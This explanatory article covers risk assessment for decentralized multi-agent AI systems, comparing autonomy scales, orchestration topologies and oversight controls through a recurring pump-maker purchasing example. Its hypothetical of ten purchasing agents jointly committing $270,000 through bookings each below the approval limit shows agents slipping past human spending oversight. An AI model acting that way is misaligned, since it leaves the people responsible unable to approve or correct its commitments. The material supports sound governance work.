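# Risk assessment for decentralized AI agent systems

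## Agents, coordinators and how a risk assessment works

Risk assessment for decentralized AI agent systems means judging what can go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do when AI agents interact and no single party directs, watches or can stop all of them. The agents may belong to different companies or meet on the open internet. Risk assessment is far older than AI. Banks, hospitals and government departments do it routinely, and they mostly assume that somebody owns whatever they are assessing. It is much less clear how well their methods work when nobody owns the whole system.

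### The agent loop

An agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs inside a software loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop that repeats three steps: plan how to make progress on the task, act with whatever tools are available, and observe the outcome. Words like "plan" describe the agent's output, not whether it has a mind. An agent plans in the sense that it produces text that would count as planning if a person wrote it.

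*Trustworthy agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent asked to file receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. The system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. A fixed script would stop there with an error. The agent might instead identify that the cap amount is missing, ask the user whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, and revise its plan after reading it.

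Nobody wrote that detour in advance. This flexibility makes agents useful but also hard to assess. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which language models and tools follow code paths that a programmer wrote beforehand. An assessor can read a workflow's steps before it runs, but not an agent's, because the agent chooses them during the run.

The model by itself only produces text. Everything else comes from the harness, which the United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its state and has effects outside itself. Some engineers use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and call the memory and tools a "scaffold". The harness sets many of the practical limits on an agent, such as which tools it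 can call, when it must wait for a person's approval, and how many times it can repeat its loop before the software stops it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses the term "action-space" for the range of things an agent can do, given its tools and its permissions on them. An agent that can only read a stock database has a small action-space. If it can also change the database and pay invoices, its action-space is much larger, even though the model is the same.

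### What links one agent to another

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents, each able to affect what another does or knows. The link between them can be a structured call from one program to another, a message in plain English, or a file that both agents read and write. Links through shared files are easy to miss. Reid and colleagues point out that assistants serving different employees can interact through shared documents, calendars or code even if nobody meant to connect them.

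Engineers have begun to standardise the deliberate links. IMDA describes two of the protocols in use, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which connects agents to each other. Where agents don't already have each other's details, they also need a registry, a directory that lists agents and how to reach them. The system's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation it serves. A counterparty is an agent that acts for a different principal on the other side of a deal.

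An organisation can run many copies of the same specification, and each running copy is a separate agent with its own context. Copies that use the same model are liable to make the same mistakes, which are known as correlated errors.

### What an orchestrator does

Most multi-agent products have an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects and checks their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) uses code review as an example. When a programmer proposes a change, the orchestrator assigns one agent to look for security holes, another to check the tests, a third to check the style and a fourth to assess whether the change fits the design of the whole program. The agents work separately, and the orchestrator merges their findings into one review.

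Checking the assembled result is at least as important a part of the orchestrator's job as splitting the task, because the worker agents usually can't do it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that these agents generally don't see the full task. Only the orchestrator has both the original request and the assembled result, so only it can compare them, but it may not do so. The same institute's 2026 report lists a "task verification gap" among its risk factors, meaning that agents check their own pieces but no agent checks the final output against what the user asked for.

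An orchestrator also makes record-keeping easy. It sends out the assignments and receives the results, so its log can cover the whole run, although it won't capture everything that happens inside each worker. Without an orchestrator, records of the run are scattered across the agents that took part.

The orchestrator also ends the run. Anthropic describes a pattern with no central coordinator, in which agents work from a common store of notes. One agent writes a finding, another reads it and adds a follow-up, the first responds, and the system keeps spending money on work that isn't converging. The designers have to supply a stopping rule, such as a time budget, a set number of rounds with nothing new, or one agent whose only job is to decide when the store holds a good enough answer.

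Coordinators have drawbacks too. Information that one worker needs from another has to pass through the orchestrator, and details get lost after several handoffs. If the orchestrator splits the task badly, the mistake affects every worker. If it crashes, everything stops, whereas agents on a shared store carry on when one of them fails. Removing the orchestrator may therefore make the system more robust to the failure of a single agent while also removing the checks, the log and the off switch.

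A global arbiter is any party, human or software, that can see, overrule and halt every agent in a system. A system can have a global arbiter without having an orchestrator. For example, a company that runs its agents without an orchestrator can still be their global arbiter because it owns the servers and holds the passwords. A peer-to-peer mesh is a multi-agent system in which agents deal with each other directly and there is no global arbiter.

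### The steps of an ordinary assessment

The common template for risk assessment is ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international standard known as ISO 31000. The standard uses "risk assessment" to mean identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, and places treatment and monitoring in the wider process. In everyday use, the term covers the whole process. "Evaluation" is more confusing because risk managers use it to mean deciding whether a risk is acceptable, while AI researchers use it to mean testing what a model can do.

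An assessor first defines the system's boundary, whom it serves, what each agent may do, and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. IMDA recommends that organisations also ask at this point whether the job needs an agent, since a fixed workflow may do it better.

The next step is to list the failure modes, the specific ways in which the system can go wrong. NSW Government's *Chapter 5*, the risk management guide for agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, describes this as identifying what can happen and why. For agents, the list can start from the risk categories in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber agency, produced with its Five Eyes intelligence partners. The categories are privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

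For each failure mode, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity and combines them into a rating. Severity is easier to estimate than likelihood. It is higher when the agent handles sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that nobody can reverse. IMDA ties likelihood to how much the agent decides for itself, how complex the task and the system are, and how much outside material the agent takes in. These factors are hard to turn into a number. Reid and colleagues, in the 2025 report, describe the science of understanding language models as in its infancy and warn that narrow benchmarks don't capture the full range of failures.

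After rating the risks, the organisation chooses controls, which are measures that make a failure less likely or limit its harm. NSW Government gives four options for each risk: treat it with further controls, accept it, share it with another party such as an insurer, or avoid it by changing or dropping the objective. The risk that remains after the controls is called the residual risk. Testing comes next, and for agents it includes deliberately attempting forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions hold. An accountable person then approves the deployment, and monitoring begins. The assessor should repeat the assessment from the start if operating conditions change.

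Dayos, a business-automation company whose case IMDA reports, did a version of this before an agent took over its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the mistake could be undone, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were rated low-severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. The scheme is sensible, and Dayos could impose it because it owned the agent.

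### From risk factor to consequence

Assessors need to understand how failures happen to have a basis for choosing one control over another. Reid and colleagues describe a causal chain in which a risk factor leads, through some mechanism, to a failure mode, which then leads to a consequence. A risk factor is a condition of the deployment that makes failure more likely, but a system can have one for years and never fail. A risk factor can contribute to several failure modes, each of which can have several causes.

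A hypothetical case in the 2025 report illustrates this chain. A manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports 10,500 units as 105,000. The procurement agent then places rush orders for materials, the planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. By the time a manager notices, the company has committed millions. The misread chart is the initial error, and the risk factor is that the agents accept each other's output without question. The failure mode is a cascade, a failure that spreads from agent to agent, and the consequence is the unnecessary spending.

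Controls act at different points on this chain. A prevention control acts before the failure. For example, the manufacturer could have had a different model read the same chart before the forecast was passed on. A recovery control acts once the failure is under way. Here, it might be an alarm on any order ten times the usual size, with a period in which staff can still cancel the order. Reid and colleagues add two supporting kinds. The other controls need foundational controls, such as logs and verified identities, to work. Assurance activities test the controls, for instance by feeding in a false forecast to see whether the alarm goes off.

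### Five assumptions

The ordinary procedure leans on a handful of beliefs about the system that assessors seldom have reason to write down:

1. If each agent is safe, the system they form is safe.
2. Some person or check catches an error before it spreads to other agents.
3. Someone can see the whole system and stop it.
4. Someone is answerable for what the system does.
5. The system that the assessor tested is the system that runs.

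Official advice on agents openly builds on some of them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to monitor their agents throughout a task and to have mechanisms that interrupt or halt them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, written for Australian government bodies, calls for a human who either approves an agent's actions or watches and can step in, and for documented accountability when the agent decides by itself. This is good advice for an agency that runs its own agents, but following it requires access to the agents, and an organisation has that access only to its own.

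### One purchasing department, three ways

For example, a company that makes water pumps might use four agents to regularly buy seals, motors and castings. The stock agent forecasts which parts will run short. The sourcing agent compares suppliers on price and delivery time. The ordering agent places orders and is the only one that can commit the company to a purchase. The payments agent matches invoices to deliveries and is the only one that can move money.

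In version A, these four agents work under an orchestrator. A request comes in for 400 shaft seals by the twentieth of the month. The orchestrator asks the stock agent to confirm the shortage, passes the quantity to the sourcing agent, compares the chosen offer with the original request and releases the order. When the seals arrive, it tells the payments agent to pay. It logs each step and closes the job. The company owns all five agents.

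Version B has the same company and four worker agents, with the same permissions, but no orchestrator. The agents message each other directly and share a database. When the stock agent posts a shortage, the sourcing agent adds a recommendation and the ordering agent acts on it. A stopping rule in the software determines when the purchase has ended. All four agents still run on the company's servers, and its IT staff can switch them off.

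In version C, the pump maker's agents deal with unfamiliar agents from other companies. Parts suppliers and freight firms list their agents in a public registry, which does not police them. The pump maker's sourcing agent searches the registry for agents that sell shaft seals and asks them for quotes. Its ordering agent negotiates a price with one of them and arranges delivery with a freight firm's agent. Each of these outside agents answers to a different principal and runs on someone else's machines. A supplier's agent may also use the registry to find a subcontractor, so the pump maker may never learn how many agents worked on its order. It can read the logs of only its own four agents, and those are the only ones it can shut down.

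Versions A and B assume that the suppliers are people, or ordinary websites with an order form. Reid and colleagues caution that organisations can wrongly assume this, because a supplier that starts using an agent adds an independently governed agent to the system. The pump maker could set up version A, change nothing, and end up partly in version C because a seal supplier had started using an agent to handle its sales inbox.

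## Autonomy levels and what they measure

The ordering agent could have the same permissions and need a manager's approval equally often in all three versions of the pump maker's purchasing department. The versions differ in who has authority over the agents around it. Most published scales would put the ordering agent at the same level in each version, because they rank agents by autonomy, roughly how much an agent does without a person's involvement.

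Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed ways of evaluating agents and found that "agent" has no standard definition. They treat autonomy as one of five dimensions along which a system can be more or less agent-like. Scales of autonomy can rank different things, such as the role left to the user, the share of a task the machine performs, or the kind of decision a person has to approve. An assessor who copies a level from one scale into a risk form designed around another may well choose the wrong controls.

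### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. They name their five levels after what the user does. They illustrate the levels with an agent producing a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, keeping its model and tools the same at every level.

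1. Operator (L1). The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. It suggests search queries, summarises a report at the click of a button and completes lines of code.
2. Collaborator (L2). The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The agent might read reports while the user analyses data. The user can take over the agent's work at any time.
3. Consultant (L3). The agent leads, but it asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which areas of the literature to explore. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over or edit its output directly.
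4. Approver (L4). The agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve or needs sign-off on a consequential action. It might request a password, or choose a format for the report and ask the user to confirm it.
5. Observer (L5). The agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but can't otherwise influence it.

A developer can hold a very capable agent at L1 by making it wait for instructions, or let a weak agent run at L5 because its job is simple. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from "agency", which roughly corresponds to the range of actions an agent can take. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes calculations all day without supervision. An assessor therefore can't tell from an autonomy level how much damage an agent could do.

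Testing an agent's level is harder than defining it. Ordinary benchmarks measure whether an agent can finish a task, which reveals little about how much its developer meant it to consult people. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent without help, and an agent that passes counts as L5. If it fails, a standby user, who can be a person or another agent, gives approvals and rejections in the next round, then offers advice in the round after that, and so on. The help the agent needed to pass determines its level. But this procedure mixes autonomy with ability. An agent that never consulted anybody but did the task badly would fail the first round and receive a lower level, even though its developer had designed it to act alone.

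### Certificates for agents that meet other agents

The five roles can also describe relations between agents, because Feng and colleagues count any person or AI that makes the initial request as a user. If a chatbot asks a specialised medical agent for information, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent may reply with a question, but it doesn't become the chatbot's user, because it didn't start the exchange. An assessor can therefore assign a level to each link in a chain of agents.

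Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels in "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer would be a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit evaluator METR or a private company. A developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests before granting the certificate or asking for changes. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate in the agent's metadata. The developer would need to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or moving it to a new environment, although small changes could get a quicker review.

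For a single agent, the certificate would help assessors decide what to test. For L4 and L5 agents, they might concentrate on long-term planning, and for L2 and L3 agents, on when the agent asks for feedback. The certificate could also expose a weakness in AI companies' safety frameworks, some of which set risk thresholds according to whether an agent can complete a dangerous task by itself. An agent might fail to earn revenue unaided but succeed once its user clicks "approve". Feng and colleagues argue that the risk from such an agent is similar to the risk from one that needs no approval.

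In multi-agent systems, developers could use the certificates to choose agents that work well together. If every agent were at L1, they would all wait for instructions, while agents all at L5 might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit the system. Feng and colleagues expect a mixture of levels, or many L2 agents, to work better, but they offer no experiment to support this.

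Before dealing with a supplier's agent, the pump maker's sourcing agent in version C could use a certificate to check how much independence that agent is allowed. However, each certificate covers one agent and depends on that agent's environment staying the same. In an open registry, the environment changes whenever an unfamiliar counterparty joins, so the issuer might have to either renew certificates constantly or let them go out of date.

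### What the laboratories rank and measure

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, includes an autonomy scale as part of a larger scheme for ranking AI capability. The scale ranks how people and AI interact, from 0 to 5: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. At Level 2, the AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. At Level 4, the AI leads and the person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks. At Level 5, the AI is fully autonomous. More capable models make higher levels possible, but designers can still choose lower ones. The paper compares this to teaching a new driver in a car with no automation, even after fully self-driving cars are available.

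The shared vocabulary can mislead readers. On the Google DeepMind scale, a "consultant" is an AI that waits for a person to call on it, while Feng and colleagues use the word for a person whom the agent calls on. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the Google DeepMind work and proposes a taxonomy of cognitive abilities, so it develops the capability side of the scheme.

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes "agenticness" rather than numbered levels. Agenticness has four components: the complexity of the goals a system can achieve, the complexity of the environments it can handle, its adaptability, and how far it can work without human intervention or supervision. Only the last resembles autonomy on the other scales. An environment with several stakeholders counts as more complex, so an agent that could handle dealings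 between companies would rate as more agentic, whether or not anyone had authority over those dealings.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, ranks systems on five levels by how far the model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on which code runs next. As the levels rise, the model chooses between two paths, then selects a tool and its inputs, then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, which the title refers to, it writes and runs new code. The paper notes that developers can combine agents into multi-agent systems, but it lists the number of agents as a feature separate from the levels.

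Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which depends on the model, the user and the product together. Researchers timed how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have replaced some approvals with monitoring. The same product can therefore operate at different autonomy levels for different users, which is a problem for any scheme that certifies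 the product.

The researchers also asked Claude to score 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. For decentralized systems, the more serious limitation is that Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate calls into sessions and had limited information about how customers had built their systems. If ten agents from different companies had been working together, the data would have shown only their individual tool calls.

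### Driving levels and the scales modelled on them

The best-known autonomy scale is for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, defines six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5), based on how much of the driving task the vehicle's system performs on a sustained basis. At Level 2, for instance, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. The scale gives regulators, manufacturers and insurers a common vocabulary, and people who write about AI agents would like a similar one.

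SAE kept this scale separate from the design of automated driving systems. In a 2021 interview, SAE described the standard as a sort of "Constitution" for definitions and said a separate document, J3131, would cover system architecture.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) faced a similar choice with uncrewed vehicles, which often work in teams. An early draft, *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003), had separate tiers for subsystems, whole systems and systems made up of other systems, so a group of robots could have its own autonomy level. The fuller version, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), scores a vehicle on three separate axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. The autonomy level is the score for human independence,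 which runs from 0 for remote control to 10 for operation with almost no human interaction. Around the middle of the scale, a person approves decisions and interacts with the vehicle 36–65% of the time.

NIST wanted the other two axes to account for cases like a washing machine, which needs no help during a cycle. Few people would call it highly autonomous, because its job and surroundings are so simple. Huang and colleagues put collaboration under mission complexity, where the most demanding missions involve a "team of teams". A robot could therefore join a larger team without its autonomy level changing, although the working group admitted that the axes overlap.

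The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has proposed a newer scale explicitly modelled on the SAE levels (Reavis, 2026, *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*). Its levels differ largely in what a person has to approve. At Level 0, the AI only gives information. A person approves each action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2. At Level 3, the AI acts freely within boundaries people set but must ask before crossing them. At Level 4, people watch for anomalies and intervene when something appears wrong. A Level 5 system sets its own goals, and Reavis, the Alliance's chief executive, thinks no business should deploy one today. Reavis offers the scale for discussion and asks whether one system might need different levels for different actions.

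Two other frameworks connect autonomy to decisions about control. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps organisations sort the agents they build into risk tiers, uses the five roles from Feng and colleagues and requires stricter governance at higher levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scheme called TGP, whose levels run from A0, where a system only observes, to A4. Unusually, TGP gives delegation its own level, A4, where a system can act and also delegate limited authority to subordinates.

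| Scale | What it ranks | Levels | Relations between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Role left to the user | 5 | One link at a time, since a user may be an agent |
| Morris and colleagues | Style of human–AI interaction | 6 | No |
| Shavit and colleagues | Four components of agenticness | None | Only as part of the environment |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Model's control over the program | 5 | As a separate feature |
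| Anthropic | Independence of individual tool calls | Scores of 1–10 | Only as messages an agent sends |
| SAE | Share of the driving task | 6 | No |
| Huang and colleagues (2007) | Human independence | 0–10 | On a separate axis |
| Reavis | What a person approves | 6 | No |
| ARC | Role left to the human user | 5 | No |
| TGP | Authority to act and delegate | 5 | Delegation to subordinates |

### Ten agents and many small bookings

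Suppose ten manufacturers each have a purchasing agent that can make freight bookings of up to $1,000 by itself and must ask a manager about larger ones. One freight firm offers discounts to companies that share trucks. Over a month, each agent books 30 places on shared trucks at $900 each and adjusts its delivery dates to match the bookings of the other nine. The agents have then committed $270,000, and all ten companies depend on one freight firm and one delivery calendar. If any company leaves, the others pay more. No manager approved the total spending or the dependence, because each booking was under the limit.

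The agents in this example made their arrangement through small purchases. For those, they are at Reavis's Level 3, since each one acts freely within a spending limit. They are at L4 on the scale from Feng and colleagues, where an agent contacts its user only about obstacles and consequential actions. An assessor who considered only the large purchases, which a person must approve, would rate each agent too low, at Reavis's Level 1. The bigger problem is that each agent would get the same score if the other nine didn't exist.

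A single agent could cause part of the problem by dividing a $27,000 contract into 30 bookings, and its owner could prevent this with a monthly spending cap. But a cap might not prevent the shared calendar or the dependence on one freight firm, since both could develop from a few cheap bookings by each company. Both are part of the arrangement between the companies, and no manager had set limits on them.

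Whether the group has high autonomy depends on the scoring method. Huang and colleagues suggest scoring a complex task either by averaging the scores of its parts or by scoring the whole directly. If each agent scores 5 for human independence, the average is also 5. But one of their measures is how much of the plan people made in advance, and the group would score close to 10 on it because nobody planned the shared calendar. The 2007 framework leaves the choice of method to further investigation. Direct scoring describes this case better, but the assessor would need access to the bookings of all ten companies. ALFUS also assumes that somebody has assigned the mission, whereas each of these agents was pursuing its own company's goals.

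A writer for eVTOL News, an aviation publication, objects to graded levels altogether, arguing that for any given task a system is either autonomous or supervised. This view is blunt but gives a clear answer here. The agents were supervised when making large purchases, but not when making small bookings or joining a ten-company freight arrangement. The approach works only if the assessor thinks to list the joint arrangement as a task.

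*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores a system by examining its orchestration code (the code that runs it) for the impact the system can have and the oversight it receives. An assessor could apply this method to each company's agent but not to the whole group, which has no shared orchestration code.

A fair defense of the scales is that their designers never meant them to classify groups. Feng and colleagues wanted to help developers design the relationship between a user and an agent, and SAE wanted to clarify what a car does and what its driver must do. A car's SAE level is useful even though it doesn't describe the rules, signals and police that govern traffic.

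The reply is right about design, but organisations also use the scales to decide how much oversight a system needs. ARC does this directly. Reavis suggests annual reviews for a Level 1 system and perhaps weekly ones at Level 4, and says more senior people should approve deployment as the level rises. Under rules like these, each manufacturer might review its own agent carefully, but nobody would review the arrangement the ten agents had created.

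Some of these scales partly cover groups, but none has a level for a group of agents that answer to different principals with nobody in charge of the whole group. The five user roles can describe a chain of requests, but the ten manufacturers' agents received ten separate requests, so the group has no single user. Even an L5 agent has a user who can switch it off, but nobody can switch off all ten. TGP covers delegation, but these agents are peers. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which ranks AI systems from fixed automation to full artificial general intelligence, includes "reliable coordination benefit" among the requirements for its second-highest level, but counts this towards an individual system's level.

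### Why decentralization needs its own entry

Autonomy is how much an agent does without its own user, and decentralization is how far the agents in a system lack a common authority. Either can be high while the other is low. In version A, the pump maker could run its ordering agent at L5 and still be able to switch off the whole department at any time. In version C, it could have a manager direct every step its own agents took and still have no authority over the freight firm's agent. An autonomy level also doesn't describe how agents connect, which is what classifications by coordination pattern cover.

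The two affect each other. If a person at every company read and approved each message, version C would be much like ordinary trade by email, which has no global arbiter either. The lack of an arbiter matters more when agents make commitments faster than people can follow them.

Decentralized work may also increase autonomy. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and an agent negotiating with 30 suppliers takes many steps.

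## Architecture classifications and where they place the coordinator

Engineers also classify multi-agent systems by which agents can exchange messages and which agent, if any, directs the rest. Some schemes have a type called "decentralized", and consultancies recommend an "agentic mesh". Both names are misleading for an assessor who needs a category for version C of the purchasing department, where agents from several companies deal with each other and nobody is in charge, because one organisation nearly always owns the whole of a "decentralized" or "mesh" system.

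### An agent system in four parts

The most exact definitions come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The researchers, from Google and MIT, wanted to compare different structures on the same tasks, so they had to specify exactly what differed between them. They write an agent system as

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

where A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is the communication topology and Ω is the orchestration policy. In the pump maker's department, A contains the stock, sourcing, ordering and payments agents. E is whatever they act on, such as the parts database and the payment system. C lists the pairs of agents that can message each other. Ω is the set of rules for combining their work and ending the run.

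Each agent has its own reasoning policy (usually a language model), a set of possible actions, a memory, and a decision function that turns the history so far into the next action. If the stock agent queries the database and finds 35 shaft seals left, the software adds the query and the answer to the history that the model reads before choosing its next step. When the history exceeds the model's context window, the software shortens it.

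In a system with an orchestrator, Ω specifies how to combine the workers' outputs, whether the orchestrator can override a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. An assessor would want to know all four for any system, and a list of which agents can message which others doesn't include them.

### Four topologies for four agents

Kim and colleagues define four multi-agent topologies by the links in C. These drawings show each one with four worker agents:

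```
Independent                  Centralized

 1   2   3   4               orchestrator
  \  |   |  /                 /  |   |  \
  aggregator                 1   2   3   4

Decentralized                Hybrid

   1 --- 2                   orchestrator
   | \ / |                    /  |   |  \
   | / \ |                   1---2   3---4
   3 --- 4
```

In the independent design, the agents never message each other. Each sends its result to an aggregator, which joins the results without comparing them. If the pump maker gave the same request to four copies of its sourcing agent, it would receive one document with four recommendations that might contradict each other.

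In the centralized design, the orchestrator exchanges messages with each worker, and the workers can't reach one another. Version A of the purchasing department has this structure.

In the decentralized design, every agent can message every other agent. Four agents form six pairs, and ten agents form 45. The formula counts each direction as a separate link, so four agents have twelve links. The agents debate in rounds, and the orchestration policy is to reach a consensus.

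The hybrid design keeps the orchestrator's links to the workers and adds links between some of the workers. The drawing shows two of these added links, but the definition doesn't specify a number. For example, the pump maker's sourcing and ordering agents might agree on a delivery date directly, while the orchestrator still decides whether to release the order.

The diagrams of the independent and centralized architectures both show four links meeting at a hub, with one diagram upside down relative to the other. The architectures differ in Ω, since the independent system's aggregator only joins text together, whereas the centralized system's orchestrator assigns work over several rounds and checks the results. An assessor therefore can't determine from a network diagram how much authority the hub has.

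Kim and colleagues also estimate how the number of calls to the language model grows. If each agent takes up to ten steps per round, and the designs that use rounds have three, a single agent makes about 10 calls and four independent agents make about 40. Four agents in either a centralized or a decentralized design make about 120, plus a few for the orchestrator or for combining the results. Leaving out the orchestrator removes few calls, because most of them come from repeated rounds.

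The paper distinguishes communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing the work). An orchestrator coordinates by splitting up the task and monitoring progress, so its instructions are distinct from the findings that pass through it. In a decentralized debate, the same messages serve both purposes. If the pump maker's agents chose a supplier by debate, its staff might find no single message in which an agent made the choice.

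### What "decentralized" leaves in place

In every design, messages travel through what Kim and colleagues call the "orchestration layer", the software that runs the experiment, so even the decentralized design is not a peer-to-peer mesh. The researchers chose the agents, limited their steps and could end the run, which made them the global arbiter even when no agent was in charge. Their decentralized design corresponds to version B, where the pump maker has no orchestrator but still owns the servers.

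The definitions also count only messages as links. A file that two agents edit belongs to the environment, E, so it doesn't appear in C. C therefore omits some of the coordination in version B, whose agents coordinate partly through a shared database. Kim and colleagues mention older "blackboard" systems, in which programs coordinate through a common store, but argue that these have limited relevance to language models because they assume structured messages. An assessor using this scheme should list shared files and databases separately.

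### Patterns from Anthropic and OpenAI

The laboratories' guides are for developers, so they classify systems by what a developer might build. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which separates workflows from agents, lists five workflow patterns:

- Prompt chaining runs several model calls in order, each working on the previous output.
- Routing sorts an incoming request and sends it to a specialised process.
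- Parallelization either divides a task into parts that run at the same time or runs the same task several times and compares the answers.
- In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a model decides during the run what the subtasks are and assigns them.
- In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model call produces a draft and another criticises it, and the cycle repeats.

In the first three patterns, a programmer fixes the possible routes beforehand, so the code is effectively the coordinator. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a model coordinates instead, although the two arrangements can look identical on a diagram.

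Even in Anthropic's shared-store pattern, which has no central coordinator, the designers set the stopping rule, so somebody owns the system and can change it.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) describes two multi-agent patterns, manager and decentralized. In the manager pattern, a central agent calls specialist agents as tools and keeps control throughout. In the decentralized pattern, agents are peers that hand work to one another. Each handoff is a one-way transfer that gives the next agent control and the conversation so far. In one of the guide's examples, a customer service agent identifies what a caller needs and then hands the conversation to an agent for technical support, sales or orders.

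In the design that Kim and colleagues call decentralized, all the agents debate and have to agree, while OpenAI's agents take turns being in charge. If the pump maker used handoffs, the request for 400 seals would go from the stock agent to the sourcing agent, then to the ordering agent, and then to the payments agent. The original request could remain in the conversation, but no agent would compare it with the delivery unless the developer had arranged a final check.

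The developer also decides which handoffs the program allows. The pump maker could remove an agent, block a route or shut down the whole chain, just as it could under the manager pattern. The choice of pattern affects which agent holds the work at a given moment, but not the company's authority over the agents.

### Four settings under one organisation

Links alone can't distinguish agents that share one job from agents that have separate jobs. In their 2025 report for Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues therefore consider five features: the network of connections, how goals are divided, how agents communicate, what roles they have, and how long they and their memories last. They use these to describe four "canonical" settings:

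1. The single agent equivalent has one agent that carries out a task from start to finish, such as a travel assistant that plans and books a trip. The report includes it because every multi-agent system inherits the failures of single agents.
2. A centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates is the arrangement in version A. Another example is a research pipeline with separate agents for finding papers, summarising them and writing code.
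3. A collaborative swarm has no central control. Its agents work on one shared problem and communicate often, as when agents with different specialties diagnose a major fault in a power network.
4. A distributed autonomous task force is also largely decentralised, but each agent has its own lasting job. The report's examples include agents for human resources, finance and IT that coordinate when an issue crosses departments.

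Version B of the purchasing department is a task force. Its agents have permanent roles, and those roles can conflict. If the pump maker told the stock agent to prevent shortages and the payments agent to conserve cash, each could follow its instructions and still make the other's job harder. A swarm has less of this problem because its agents share a goal, although they may reinforce each other's mistakes. The older report's distinction between swarms and task forces is useful because Kim and colleagues could assign the same links to both.

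The task force also comes closest to version C. Its agents start without full knowledge of the network and have to discover and negotiate with agents they haven't dealt with before. Unlike in an open market, an unfamiliar agent here might just belong to another department. Reid and colleagues assume that all agents share infrastructure, follow common rules on access and resources, and belong to a trusted network whose members have proved their identity. One organisation controls how all of them are set up.

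The report excludes "fully open multi-agent markets", calls the study of governed systems an initial step, and leaves separately governed agents to future work. An assessor who matched version C to the task force because both involve discovery and negotiation would wrongly assume that version C also has the task force's shared rules and verified identities.

### What the standards bodies distinguish

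Under an executive order of September 29, 2026, US federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The new term in the title of a recent document from NIST, the US standards institute, doesn't mean that the document covers only systems smarter than people.

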